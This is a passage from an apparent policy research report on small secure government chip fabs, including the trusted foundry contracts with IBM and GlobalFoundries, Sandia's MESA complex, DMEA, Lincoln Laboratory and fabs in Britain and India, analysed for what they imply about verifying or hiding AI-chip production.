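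A later contract required GlobalFoundries to be able to supply at least 1,200 8-inch wafers of custom chips a year. By area, that equals about 530 of the 300-millimeter wafers used in today's advanced fabs, or roughly half a day's work for a plant that starts 30,000 a month. The 1,200 wafers were also less than a fifth of what the NSA's own fab was starting in the late 1990s. Actual orders may have been much larger than the minimum.

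An order that small would be about 0.15 percent of the fab's yearly production, much less than normal variations in yield, so even the fab's total wafer count would be unlikely to reveal it. A state that wanted to divert wafers for AI chips would need many more of them, so it could not count on these variations to hide the diversion.

Security rules further reduced the number of possible suppliers. Radack and colleagues reported that US chip companies employed many engineers who were not US citizens, which made it hard for the companies to meet the requirements for trusted status or export-controlled work. The companies were generally willing to serve the government, but not if it burdened their commercial business. In 2005 the Defense Science Board believed that most leading-edge foundries were foreign-controlled and outside the country, with IBM and possibly Texas Instruments as exceptions.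 Intel had leading-edge fabs in the United States and made some chips for defense customers, but it was not part of the program.

Building a new government fab was also a difficult option. Radack and colleagues argued that no single plant could make everything the military used, because the range of processes was too wide.

### The sale of IBM's fabs

In 2005 the Defense Science Board warned that contracts with the existing trusted foundries were only a temporary solution. IBM announced in October 2014 that it was giving up chip manufacturing, and GlobalFoundries completed its takeover of the business in July 2015. In October 2015 GAO told Congress that the Pentagon's access to IBM's technologies had become uncertain. GAO put much of the blame on the Pentagon, which had relied on one supplier and had not pursued alternatives when its advisers called for them.

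The fabs' new owner, GlobalFoundries, had its headquarters in the United States, but its only shareholder was the government of Abu Dhabi (Associated Press, 2016). This was awkward for a program meant to keep secrets from foreigners. Radack and colleagues point out that a foreign purchase can end a company's accreditation, but the government allowed the fabs in Vermont and New York to stay in the program. It signed the contracts with a US subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, possibly to keep the cleared work at a distance from the owner.

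At about the same time, in 2015, DMEA took over the program from the NSA, according to Database Trends and Applications' *IBM Expands Services to the Department of Defense*. In 2016 GlobalFoundries said its new agreement would last seven years, but it later called its 2023 contract the third ten-year contract in a row. GlobalFoundries probably inherited the remainder of a contract that IBM had signed with the NSA in about 2013, which would explain the discrepancy. The federal record on G2Xchange, another contract database, supports this by describing the 2016 contract as a transfer from the NSA.

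IBM kept no stake in the fabs after selling them to a foreign-owned company, but it continued to provide security for the classified work inside. The new owner ran the machines while IBM, an American contractor, helped protect the secret designs.

### GlobalFoundries gives up the race

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries suspended work on its 7-nanometer process and decided to concentrate on 14 and 12 nanometers. Few customers needed anything finer, and the company doubted it would earn back the development cost. The Pentagon was too small a customer to have much say. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute told Semiconductor Engineering that defense chips were perhaps 1 or 2 percent of demand for the big foundries, and that many companies saw the business "as an annoyance".

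People in the defense industry disagreed about how much harm the decision did. A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association had already warned in 2017 that the lack of accredited fabs at advanced nodes could cause a crisis for the Pentagon. Fritze thought it was not yet a crisis, because most military systems used chips that were several generations old, but he expected new AI hardware to need better ones. Both views fit what followed, as the fabs kept supplying the military while the department looked elsewhere for more advanced chips and eventually turned to Intel.

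Even GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometer chips were not fully trusted at first, because the newer fab that made them, in Malta, New York, had only Category 2 status in 2018. The most advanced standard process in the Category 1A fabs was still 32 nanometers, the same node as the shared run the program started in 2010. DMEA accredited Malta for Category 1A in 2023, including its 12-nanometer process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). By then most AI chips came from 5-nanometer processes, about two generations ahead.

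The delay makes the program look weaker on technology than it did under IBM. In 2010 the government could get secure chips that were close to the leading edge because IBM was already making such chips for its own commercial reasons. When the supplier changed its strategy, its secure fabs fell behind along with its ordinary ones. A state that relied on a company's fab for secret AI chips would face the same problem unless it could order the company to keep investing.

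### What the security costs

The present arrangement consists of a ten-year manufacturing contract that DMEA awarded to GlobalFoundries in September 2023 and a security contract that it awarded to IBM in 2024. The IBM contract replaced one from 2019, which Defense Mirror's *US DoD Awards IBM $275M Contract to Enable “Trusted” Semiconductor Manufacturing* described as an extra layer of security that let the government make classified masks and wafers in an "open" commercial fab.

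The published contract values are ceilings on what the government may order. The amounts it has obligated, or legally committed to pay, are far smaller.

| Year | Company | Work | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | IBM | Security | $275 million | $15.6 million |
| 2023 | GlobalFoundries | Manufacturing | $3,127 million | $17.3 million |
| 2024 | IBM | Security | $576 million | $27.0 million |

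The 2019 figures come from GovCon Wire's *IBM Receives $275M Defense Semiconductor Supply Chain Security IDIQ*, the 2023 figures from AFCEA's *Department of Defense Awards Contract for Microelectronics*, and the 2024 figures from AFCEA's *Department of Defense Contracts Semiconductors*. Both AFCEA pages reproduce government contract notices.

If the two current contracts reached their ceilings, the government would pay IBM about 18 cents for each dollar it paid GlobalFoundries. But by the end of May 2025 the government had obligated only $188.2 million to GlobalFoundries for chips, or 6 percent of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003*. At that pace the ten-year total would be about $1.1 billion. If IBM still reached its ceiling, security would cost more than 50 cents per dollar of manufacturing. Security costs may well not fall in proportion to orders, because guards and secure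 computer systems cost about the same however many secret wafers the fab makes.

Neither ratio is a precise measure. IBM's contract covers more than security. *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (Cooper, 2023) lists program management, engineering services and computer licenses as well as surveillance and the maintenance of secure infrastructure. GlobalFoundries must also have its own security costs, which its prices presumably include. There is no published total of what IBM has received since the award. A summary of the solicitation in HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity, Single Award (IBM) Task Order Contract* (2023) gives a minimum of $500 million, but this is hard to reconcile with the $27 million the government obligated at the start.

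DMEA did not invite other companies to compete for the security work. It justified this by citing IBM's specialized skills, gained over twelve years of designing custom chips and security systems for the program. The manufacturing contract was open to competition, but only GlobalFoundries bid. The government therefore depended on one company for security and another for manufacturing.

The government also supports these fabs outside the program. The Commerce Department awarded GlobalFoundries $1.587 billion for Malta and Burlington under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes domestic chip production. NIST lists an expected investment of $14 billion for the project. The grant is more than eight times what the military had obligated under the 2023 contract by May 2025. The figures for the secure program exclude such subsidies and the commercial customers' share of the equipment costs.

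The program was still running in April 2026, when DMEA placed a one-year, $26.5 million order for work at Essex Junction through March 2027. The manufacturing contract allows new orders until September 2033.

### What outsiders could learn

The government and its suppliers have published a great deal about the program. DMEA keeps a public list of accredited companies, and contract notices name the towns where the work takes place. Companies advertise their status because it helps them win orders. SkyWater, a foundry with a fab in Minnesota, announced that DMEA had given its Florida packaging plant Category 1A accreditation, Defense and Munitions reported. Thomas Sonderman, SkyWater's president, said the company's "trusted mindset" also helped in its dealings with other customers.

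Contract law sometimes made public details that a company preferred to withhold. In 2016 a GlobalFoundries spokesman told Vermont Public that the new defense contract did not involve high volumes, but would not disclose its value. A year later the government announced that it was exercising a one-year option worth $99.8 million, according to AFCEA's *Defense Microelectronics Activity Modifies GlobalFoundries Contract*. The government later added $400 million, partly for last orders of chips made on processes that were being retired, which brought the contract's total value to $1.1 billion.

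These documents omit the chip designs and the number of chips for each weapon or agency. The notices describe the purchases only as custom integrated circuits and related services. The 2023 solicitation names the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, as one of the agencies that fund orders, but it does not link any order to a particular warhead. The number of chips the government received cannot be calculated from the published payments, because they cover a mix of prototypes, production and licenses at prices that are not public. The Pentagon also judged some of the information in GAO's 2015 review too sensitive to release.

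Public sources are also sometimes vague about where the work takes place. GovCon Wire listed Maryland and Idaho among the places where IBM would work under the 2019 security contract, although neither state appears in the manufacturing contract. IBM later received accreditation for security services at what the Defense Microelectronics Activity called "a U.S.-based advanced microelectronics manufacturer". The announcement did not name the company, which may have been GlobalFoundries.

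## Sandia's MESA complex and chips for nuclear weapons

Some of the chips in a nuclear weapon must work after decades in storage, and perhaps through a burst of radiation that would stop an ordinary computer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, helps fund orders at GlobalFoundries, but it gets its most radiation-resistant chips from a government-owned plant at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The plant is part of a complex called Microsystems Engineering, Science and Applications, or MESA.

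Like the NSA's old fab at Fort Meade, MESA makes classified chips in small numbers on government land. Sandia has published much more about MESA than the NSA ever did about its fab, including the details of MESA's main manufacturing process.

### Two fabs in Albuquerque

The MESA complex is on Kirtland Air Force Base, according to AFCEA's *Sandia Leans Into Artificial Intelligence*. Sandia was making radiation-hardened chips long before it built MESA. McCormick (2015), in *Nanodevices and Micro Technology*, dates Sandia's first laboratory for them to 1972 and its first fab to 1976. By 1985, Sandia's engineers had designed and built circuits for Galileo, a NASA probe to Jupiter.

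Sandia completed its present silicon fab in 1988 and a second fab, the MicroFab, in 2006, according to *MESA complex starts largest production series in its history* (Holmes, 2015). The MicroFab works with compound semiconductors, materials such as gallium arsenide that combine two or more elements. It makes transistors that can withstand neutrons, which damage silicon by knocking atoms out of place.

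MESA covers about 400,000 square feet, most of it offices and laboratories. *Low Volume, High Mix R&D and High Reliability Production at Sandia* (List, 2022) gives 65,000 square feet of cleanroom. The silicon fab has 12,500 square feet of class 1 space, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services*. Class 1 is ten times as strict as class 10, the standard of the NSA's larger cleanroom.

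Sandia says that more than 650 people work at MESA, including designers, researchers and test engineers. This may not be a careful count, since the same "more than 650" appears in Sandia presentations from 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2022. There does not seem to be a public figure for the two fabs alone. Holmes wrote that more than 100 people helped prepare the silicon fab for a large production run that began in 2014, and that the fab normally runs 24 hours a day, five days a week. A fab staff in the low hundreds would fit those facts, but this is a guess.

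The contractor that runs MESA for the government was a Lockheed Martin subsidiary in 2016 and a Honeywell subsidiary by 2020. Honeywell had also made its own radiation-hardened chips, and in 2005 GAO listed it and BAE Systems as the only two commercial suppliers still able to meet the military's radiation requirements.

At that time Sandia was only the backup. Its officials told GAO that the Pentagon had not asked them to produce any chips in recent years, and the Pentagon supplied only about 1 percent of Sandia's microelectronics research money. By 2025, Sandia Lab News' *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security* (2025) was quoting Laura McGill, the laboratory's director, as calling MESA "the nation's only source of trusted strategic rad-hardened microelectronics". "Strategic" means able to survive the radiation of a nuclear war. Other companies make chips for less extreme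 conditions. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon was giving SkyWater up to $170 million to develop a 90-nanometer radiation-hardened process for satellites and military equipment, with less strict requirements than Sandia's.

### Why the chips use an old process

MESA makes its silicon chips for warheads with CMOS7, a 350-nanometer process. Tom's Hardware says that generation first appeared in consumer chips in 1994. Sandia's public fact sheet, *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology*, lists 24 mask levels, five layers of metal wiring and a 3.3-volt supply. Each wafer therefore goes through about two dozen rounds of lithography.

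CMOS7 is also a silicon-on-insulator process, meaning a layer of oxide separates the transistors from the rest of the wafer below. Radiation passing through silicon leaves electric charge behind. In an ordinary chip, some of the charge from deep in the wafer reaches the transistors and disturbs them. The buried oxide in CMOS7 blocks most of that charge.

A steady dose of radiation gradually builds up trapped charge in a chip's insulating layers, and Sandia National Laboratories explains that this damage becomes easier to manage below 90 nanometers. Sudden effects become harder to manage at finer nodes, because smaller transistors hold less charge and are easier to upset. A single particle can flip a stored bit, and the flash from a nuclear explosion can drive current through the whole chip at once. Sandia adds resistors and a special transistor structure to CMOS7 to reduce these upsets.

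Warheads also need analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sensor readings. Large transistors suit these circuits better than small ones because they match one another more closely, leak less current and tolerate higher voltages, so a circuit can handle a wider range of signals. Sandia also argues that larger devices, if properly designed and made, can better withstand shock and temperature changes.

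The long life of a warhead is another reason to keep an old process. IBM typically retired a process after about ten years. Sandia was offering outside customers shared runs on CMOS7 by 2010, and *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities* still lists 350 nanometers as a production process. List writes that Sandia generally wants commitments of 10 to 30 years from its industrial partners.

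MESA's engineers would have the same reasons to use large transistors even if nothing they made was secret, so MESA is weak evidence that secrecy makes a fab fall behind. But the large transistors are only partly a choice. Tom's Hardware reported that a senior manager at MESA also wanted denser and more complex logic. Sanchez and Molley (2016), in *Sandia National Laboratories Microelectronics Overview*, listed a 180-nanometer successor, CMOS8, as already in development.

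Sandia has taken most of a decade to move one step to CMOS8, a 180-nanometer process that industry had long since moved past. Sandia News' *National Security*, a summary of recent work that runs into early 2026, puts CMOS8 at level 5 of 9 for technology readiness and level 4 of 10 for manufacturing readiness. Sandia's list of capabilities nevertheless includes 180 nanometers under "full flow production". That may mean only that the fab can run the whole process from start to finish, not that it is delivering chips for warheads.

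Sandia also designs chips that it cannot make. According to its fact sheet, it offers design work for processes down to 7 nanometers, so other companies' fabs have to make the chips with finer features. *Sandia National Laboratories Microsystems Capabilities* (McCormick 2020) describes a $9 million research project to put a slow, trusted processor from the government's fab in the same package as a fast commercial chip, so that the processor can supervise the chip. MESA would then need to make only the part that most needs to be trusted. This would not help a state that wanted secret computing power, because the fast chip would still come from a commercial fab.

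### A thousand wafers a year

According to Sanchez and Molley, the silicon fab was starting 1,000 wafers a year in 2016, each 6 inches across. The NSA's fab had started about that many every month. A commercial fab that starts 30,000 of today's 300-millimeter wafers a month processes the same area of silicon in about six hours.

The production run that began in October 2014 was the largest in MESA's history. Holmes wrote that it supplied chips for the B61-12 bomb, an alteration to the W88 submarine-missile warhead, and a new fuze for the W87 land-based missile warhead. The run covered ten different custom chips and was due to last through 2018. It needed more than three times as many chips as MESA's previous warhead job, which was for the W76-1. The fab had finished the wafers for that job in 2009.

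Preparation started in July 2011, more than three years before the first wafer. Managers worked through a list of 1,000 items while the fab kept making prototypes for other customers.

Seven of the ten chips began as partly finished "base wafers", which the fab made ahead of time, stored, and later turned into particular products. Sandia sells a similar product, ViArray, in which the fab customizes a standard chip by adding the connections between its metal layers. The main purpose is to save time and money, but the method probably helps with secrecy too, because a stored base wafer carries little information about the final circuit. Sandia also says that the regular layout makes the chips easier to verify.

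After the chips are cut and packaged, they go through a long series of tests, which List describes. Staff first test each chip electrically, then run it under operating conditions so that weak parts fail early, a step called burn-in. They test the survivors again, put them through hot and cold cycles, and give them a final electrical test. They also run a sample of chips to destruction, in tests meant to represent a lifetime of service or more. Sandia set up its own packaging line so that it would not depend on a trusted outside supplier, although it can also send work out.

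The public figures on deliveries are hard to interpret. McCormick's 2015 presentation lists more than 25,000 custom silicon chips delivered for the three weapons, and Sanchez and Molley gave a figure of 30,000 in 2016. The 2015 figure may include planned deliveries, because a Sandia timeline describes 25,000 as the number of chips the lab was providing over ten years.

In 2020 McCormick gave a larger total of about 300,000 parts across 44 products, only 13 of which were CMOS7 chips. The others included radio-frequency circuits, light sensors and devices from the MicroFab, which had accounted for more than 150,000 deliveries in the earlier presentations. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many silicon chips MESA can make, and McCormick did not give the period it covers.

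As with the NSA's fab, the wafer count is a poor guide to output. Even the highest figure for silicon chips is small for a fab that starts 1,000 wafers a year. One of Sandia's larger chips, the Eiger version of ViArray, measures 12 by 12 millimeters, so about 95 fit on a 6-inch wafer. A year's wafers would have room for about 95,000, roughly three times the total deliveries that Sandia reported in 2016, and the gap would be wider for smaller chips. Much of the difference presumably went to prototypes, research, storage and destructive tests, though the fab's yield does not appear to be public.

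### What the complex cost

In GAO's 2005 survey, Sandia estimated that replacing the silicon fab's equipment would cost $250 million, which was high for a plant that mostly did research. GAO explained that Sandia had to keep the ability to produce chips, whereas a research laboratory can buy one tool at a time and often uses secondhand or donated ones.

Sandia was then partway through building the wider complex. Sandia National Laboratories' *Microsystems and Engineering Sciences Applications (MESA) Project* gives an October 2002 estimate of $518.5 million, with completion due in May 2011. The project finished in September 2008 and cost $468.5 million, about 10 percent less than planned. That total covers laboratories, offices and the MicroFab as well as new tools for the silicon fab, so it is not the price of one chip plant. It also excludes the cost of the 1988 building.

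MESA received about $50 million a year in basic funding in 2015, according to Holmes. If all of it had gone to the silicon fab, it would have come to $50,000 for each wafer started. The real cost per wafer must be different, since the basic funding also supported other work and individual weapons programs paid for extra staff and materials.

The sums are small compared with the nuclear weapons budget. Congress provided $20.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. A fab costing $50 million a year would use about a quarter of 1 percent of that. Sandia had no need to hide the spending, but a government that wanted to hide a fab of this size could probably list it under another budget heading. A fab for modern AI chips would be much harder to hide this way.

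### The move to larger wafers

By the 2010s the silicon fab's equipment was wearing out. Sandia planned to spend $150 million over seven years to replace old tools and move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. The main reason for the change was that most of the industry had stopped using 6-inch wafers. Tom's Hardware reported that parts and raw materials for the old tools had become difficult to find. Larger wafers also usually make chips cheaper.

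*MESA fabs get an upgrade*, an article in Sandia Lab News, describes the conversion, which began in August 2018 after six years of planning. Staff had to modify or replace every machine that touched a wafer. One was an eight-foot-tall implanter, which fires charged atoms into the silicon. Workers knocked down a wall to get it out, then raised the ceiling and reinforced the floor for its ten-foot replacement.

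Installing the tools was the first of four stages. Engineers then had to adjust hundreds of related settings until the new machines produced the same chips as the old ones, work that Sandia expected to finish in 2021. The laboratory paid 85 percent of the cost from the fab's normal operating budget, partly by reassigning its own staff during the conversion. It expected the conversion to keep production going through 2040.

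The episode shows that even a government fab with a captive customer depends on ordinary suppliers. Sandia was happy with its chips but had to rebuild its production line because other chipmakers had changed their wafer size. An undeclared fab would face the same problem. Unless its owner stockpiled spare parts and wafers or made them domestically, it would have to keep buying them for as long as the plant operated, and each purchase would give outsiders a chance to notice the plant.

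Sandia has considered a larger replacement for some time. McCormick's 2015 timeline included a new foundry for radiation-hardened chips in 2027. In 2016, Sanchez and Molley described a "National Center for Trusted Microelectronics" that might use 90-nanometer technology and tools for 12-inch wafers after 2025.

Sandia has more recently described more modest plans. Sandia News reports that the laboratory secured budget requests for two projects. One would spend $30 million on new cleanroom space for advanced lithography tools, and the other would modernize the aging silicon fab. Both were due to reach "critical decision zero" in fiscal 2026. At that stage, the Department of Energy approves the need for a project but has not yet chosen a design or set a firm price.

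The original MESA project took about nine years from the start of conceptual design to completion. At that pace, a project approved in 2026 would be ready in about 2035. The two new projects may well go faster because they are smaller, but warhead programs will need chips in the meantime. The department's budget for fiscal 2027 supports seven warhead modernization programs at once. The B61-12 and W88 work that occupied the fab from 2014 has moved to routine maintenance. Sandia has been testing custom chips for the controller of a newer warhead, the W80-4.

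### What Sandia publishes, and what it withholds

An outsider can learn MESA's location, wafer size, process and approximate volume online. Sandia releases photographs of the complex and of staff working inside it, often naming them. Its managers give interviews to the trade press about equipment upgrades. Senior Energy Department officials gave speeches when the complex opened, and Sandia quoted them in *DOE/NNSA dedicates half-billion-dollar microsystems engineering sciences complex at Sandia*.

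Sandia has offered outside customers shared wafer runs at the fab since 2010. It supplies them with a design kit that includes models of the CMOS7 transistors and a library of ready-made circuits. Access to the silicon processes is subject to US arms export rules. The fab also does less sensitive work, and McCormick's 2020 presentation shows one shared run of optical chips for five universities, including Columbia and Caltech.

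Sandia is this open partly because it wants more users. Sanchez and Molley told their audience in 2016 that MESA could serve other government agencies and was keen to work with them. The NSA had advertised its fab for similar reasons. Sandia also needs to recruit engineers and work with universities, which would be difficult if it could not describe its equipment.

Nuclear deterrence may give U.S. officials another reason to talk publicly about reliable chips and modern production, because an enemy has to believe that American warheads would work. A state making AI chips in violation of a treaty would have no such incentive.

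Sandia is much less open about the circuits themselves. The Pentagon has accredited MESA to make both unclassified and classified chips, and List notes that much of Sandia's work is classified. Sandia has named the three weapons in the 2014 production run and said they use ten types of chip. It has not explained what each chip does, beyond general descriptions of its products such as "secure microcontrollers" and "tamper resistant" circuits.

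Sandia is also careful about disclosing radiation limits. The CMOS7 fact sheet gives the voltage and the number of metal layers, but Sandia provides the radiation performance only in response to "qualified inquiries". The limits may not all be formally classified, but an enemy who knew them could estimate how close a defensive nuclear explosion would have to be to disable an incoming warhead.

Sandia's delivery totals combine several weapons, and the number of chips in each weapon does not appear to be public. An outsider who knew that number and the deliveries for each weapon could estimate how many warheads were getting new parts.

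## Small government chip lines in the United States, Britain and India

The NSA's fab and Sandia's MESA complex were the most expensive of the US government's chip plants. Several smaller ones did research, built prototypes or kept old parts in production, and Britain and India also own fabs that supply their militaries. These plants show roughly how cheaply a state can make chips if it accepts old technology and small numbers. They are probably also the easiest kind of fab to hide, since the smallest would fit on one floor of an office building.

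### The eight plants in GAO's survey

In a review that ended in January 2005, GAO asked all eight facilities the Pentagon had identified the same questions. The last column of the table gives each facility's own estimate of the cost of replacing its equipment.

| Facility | Work | Cleanroom (square feet) | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, Ohio | Research on sensors | 6,000 at class 100, with class 10 modules | $13 million |
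| Army Research Laboratory, Maryland | Research on radio, optical and power electronics | 10,000 at class 100; 4,800 at class 10 | $42 million |
| Naval Research Laboratory, Washington, D.C. | Research on materials | 5,000 at class 100, with class 10 modules | $20–30 million |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Massachusetts | Research; a few experimental sensors | 10,000 at class 100; 8,100 at class 10 | $40 million |
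| Sandia, New Mexico | Research; backup production of radiation-hardened chips | 12,500 at class 1 | $250 million |
| Navy fab, San Diego | Research; backup production of radiation-hardened chips | 7,900 at class 100, with class 10 modules | $30 million |
| NSA, Fort Meade | Production of encryption chips | 20,000 at class 10 | $1.7 billion, including building work |
| DMEA, Sacramento | Production of discontinued chips | 5,500 at class 100, with class 5–10 modules | $12 million |

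Apart from Sandia and the NSA, the facilities could have replaced all their equipment for about $160 million between them.

GAO left universities and commercial firms out of its table, even those that did military work. It omitted BAE Systems and Honeywell, the government's two commercial suppliers of radiation-hardened chips, although the government had recently helped pay to upgrade their fabs. It also omitted IBM, which was about to take over production of the NSA's classified chips. The table may have included every government plant, but it was a poor guide to where the United States made its secure chips. A treaty that required states to declare only the fabs they owned would also miss commercial fabs that make secure chips.

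### DMEA's fab for discontinued chips

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which also accredits trusted suppliers, set up its fab at McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento. Rhea described the plans in an article written before 2001. Chipmakers were abandoning 5-volt chips for ones that ran at 3.3 volts or less, but many weapons still needed 5-volt chips, and the military thought redesigning those weapons and requalifying their software would cost too much. DMEA planned to spend about $10 million on a small line that would start at 1 micron and reach 0.35 micron by 2001. It would process 10 to 20 wafers a week at first, in batches of five, and eventually 100 a week.

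The fab opened in November 2003, at least about three years late. At the time of GAO's survey, its main cleanroom was about the size of two tennis courts. DMEA acquired production lines that companies were giving up and reverse-engineered chips that their makers no longer supplied.

After someone complained to a Pentagon hotline that the fab was not doing its job, auditors looked at how much it had made. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Hotline Allegations Concerning the Defense Microelectronics Activity* (2020) covers January 2014 to June 2019, when the armed services and other defense agencies sent DMEA 908 requests for help. DMEA used its fab for five of them and found solutions for 882 without it, mostly through contractors or GlobalFoundries.

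Those five requests required five batches of wafers. Two batches yielded 400 chips for a secure communications system on aircraft such as the F-15, and the other three yielded 130 bare dies for research. If each batch had five wafers, as DMEA originally planned, the total was 25 wafers, or two to three weeks' work at the lowest production rate planned for the opening.

Over the same period DMEA spent $32.4 million to maintain the fab, about $61,000 for every chip or die it delivered. That is almost $6 million a year, about half the $12 million that DMEA had told GAO it would need to replace all the fab's equipment. Second-hand tools made the fab cheap to equip, but DMEA had to pay for staff, chemicals, gases and repairs whether or not anyone ordered chips.

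The low use was partly deliberate. DMEA does not compete with industry, so it first looks for existing stock or a company that can make the part. If it still has to design the chip, it offers the job to the company that licensed the manufacturing process before using its own fab. Its customers told the auditors that without DMEA they would have had to find another fab. The one who needed the 400 aircraft chips said this would have been difficult because only the government had the right to use some of the drawings. The Pentagon's acting research director objected that there were few domestic sources of military chips and that the supply was increasingly at risk. The fab can be defended as insurance, but DMEA had never studied whether it was worth the price.

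DMEA had already tried to replace it. In 2010 the agency began planning a fab for smaller, more advanced circuits, and construction started in 2017. Two years later DMEA reported a three-year delay and said the project would cost $193 million more than the original estimate of $174 million. Outside reviewers found that other suppliers could do the same work for less, and the Pentagon stopped construction in May 2019.

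The auditors also asked the Pentagon to assess whether it still needed the old fab. The Pentagon agreed, but the result does not appear to be public. In 2026 the *Organic Engineering* web page of the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) listed the manufacture of high-voltage and radio-frequency components "for sensitive military applications", but not where DMEA made them. Its *Rapid Assured Access (R2A)* notice (2026) sought outside foundries that could take on projects of any size and classification. DMEA evidently expects to send much of its work elsewhere, although the old line may still be running.

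Even when DMEA makes a chip itself, it sends the design to a commercial company that makes the masks. The NSA made its own masks at Fort Meade. A small fab may not have enough work to justify a mask shop, in which case it has to trust another supplier with its designs.

### Lincoln Laboratory's research fab

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory as a federally funded research center. Its fab mostly makes experimental devices that have no commercial source, such as parts for a satellite sensor that GAO described. The laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory* web page says that about 60 technicians, engineers and scientists staff the fab in three shifts a day, five days a week. This is one of the few published headcounts for a secure fab, and it suggests that a small line can run around the clock with a workforce small enough to vet fairly easily.

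The fab has improved its tools since GAO's visit without growing much. *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023), MIT Lincoln Laboratory's brochure for potential users, lists more than 100 machines and a set of 90-nanometer tools for 200-millimeter wafers. It describes all 18,000 square feet of cleanroom as class 10, but the web page still gives the split between class 10 and class 100 that GAO reported. The laboratory calls the fab the US government's most capable, though commercial fabs introduced 90-nanometer chips about twenty years before the brochure came out.

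Lincoln Laboratory's main contribution to production has been a manufacturing process. In the mid-1990s, with money from DARPA, it began work on silicon-on-insulator chips with an especially thin layer of silicon, and it eventually developed a 90-nanometer version that could withstand extreme radiation. SkyWater Technology (2020) announced that it had licensed this process for its own trusted fab, where the Pentagon was already paying for the radiation-hardened project worth up to $170 million. Lincoln Laboratory could invent the process and make prototypes, but the Pentagon wanted a commercial fab to make the chips in quantity. A state could likewise develop a secret process in a small laboratory, but it would need a much larger plant to use it at scale.

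The government has also paid for a new building at Lincoln Laboratory for compound semiconductors and advanced packaging. MIT News' *Construction contract awarded for new semiconductor facility at MIT Lincoln Laboratory* reported the project's cost as $279 million, nearly seven times the 2005 equipment estimate for the older fab. The Air Force expected the building to be finished in 2025, according to the Air Force Civil Engineer Center's *MIT Lincoln Laboratory construction*, but it is unclear whether it opened on time.

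### When the main customer leaves

The Navy's fab in San Diego made radiation-hardened chips for its main customer, the Trident submarine missile program, until a commercial supplier took over production. The Navy then kept the fab as a backup in case the supplier failed. When the Trident program stopped paying for this too, the fab's officials decided it cost too much to run, and it closed on October 31, 2004.

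The Navy command that had owned the fab still occasionally needed unusual chips. In 2015 and 2018, DMEA made the command 90 research dies for experiments with optical circuits.

The fab at Newton Aycliffe, in northeast England, depended on commercial orders. Fujitsu opened the plant in 1991, according to Computing's *UK government acquires semiconductor factory to secure military supply*, and it later passed to the American company Coherent. The plant makes chips from gallium arsenide, which suits high-frequency circuits such as those in radar. Silicon UK reported in *Government Nationalises One Of UK's Last Semiconductor Factories*, citing the Daily Telegraph, that the site was at risk of closure or sale after Apple dropped it as a supplier.

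Britain's Ministry of Defence bought the plant in September 2024. Healey (2024), the defence secretary, told Parliament that it was the only secure British facility able to make gallium arsenide chips, which the military uses in fighter jets and other systems. He put the price at around £20 million and said the country could not let the company "get into the wrong hands or to go under", according to Forces News' *MOD strengthens defence supply chain it snaps semiconductor factory*.

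The purchase saved 100 jobs at a 310,000-square-foot plant, Keighley (2025) wrote in *New plans for revival of semiconductor business*. The building was very large for so few people because operations had shrunk under the plant's American owners. An analyst estimating its output from a satellite image would probably have guessed far too high. The plant, now called Octric Semiconductors, has since been working to restore its capacity. Power Electronics World's *MoD to put £200m into UK compound semi fab* reported that the ministry would invest a further £200 million, ten times the purchase price, partly to add gallium nitride chips.

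Losing a customer does not always close a government fab. DMEA's fab stayed open for years with almost no orders, while the San Diego fab closed and the Newton Aycliffe fab was sold. Whether the government had another source seems to have mattered more. The Navy had a commercial supplier, with Sandia as a backup, but Britain had no other secure plant for gallium arsenide. The Pentagon abandoned DMEA's new fab once reviewers found cheaper alternatives. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a state with no legal way to buy AI chips might keep paying for a very inefficient fab.

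### Mohali and the price of modernization

India's government has kept a fab running for decades despite heavy criticism. The Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, Punjab, has designed and made chips since 1983, mainly for space, defense and medical customers, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. Its 180-nanometer line for 8-inch wafers shares a building with a 6-inch line for tiny mechanical devices such as pressure sensors.

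The main line could start 700 wafers a month in early 2025, according to Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025). By area, that is about a quarter more silicon than the NSA's fab was processing in the late 1990s. But Mohali's old machines often need repairs. Tewari complained of decades of losses, obsolete technology and repeated delays to the upgrade in a statement to India's parliament, *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory (SCL)*.

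In 2025 the laboratory invited bids to raise its capacity to at least 1,500 wafers a month and to add three variants of the 180-nanometer process, for radio circuits, high-voltage circuits and image sensors. The plan included no finer node. The government promised 45 billion rupees and ruled out privatization, according to Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali*. DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test* puts that sum at about $505 million. By February 2026 the government had earmarked 9 billion rupees, a fifth of the promised amount, according to Projects Today's *Centre earmarks Rs 900-cr for Mohali’s Semiconductor Laboratory modernisation* (2026).

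To attract bidders, the Semi-Conductor Laboratory had to publish a lot about its fab. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Augmentation & Enhancement of Existing 8-inch Fab* has appendices on the fab's machines, gas cabinets, utilities and process features, and on the layout of the floor beneath the cleanroom. India's embassy in Paris posted the document online. The laboratory reserved some information for companies that passed the first stage of bidding, which could also ask to visit the site. A government that wanted to hide such a fab could not openly invite bids like this, and would have to approach suppliers privately or do the work itself.

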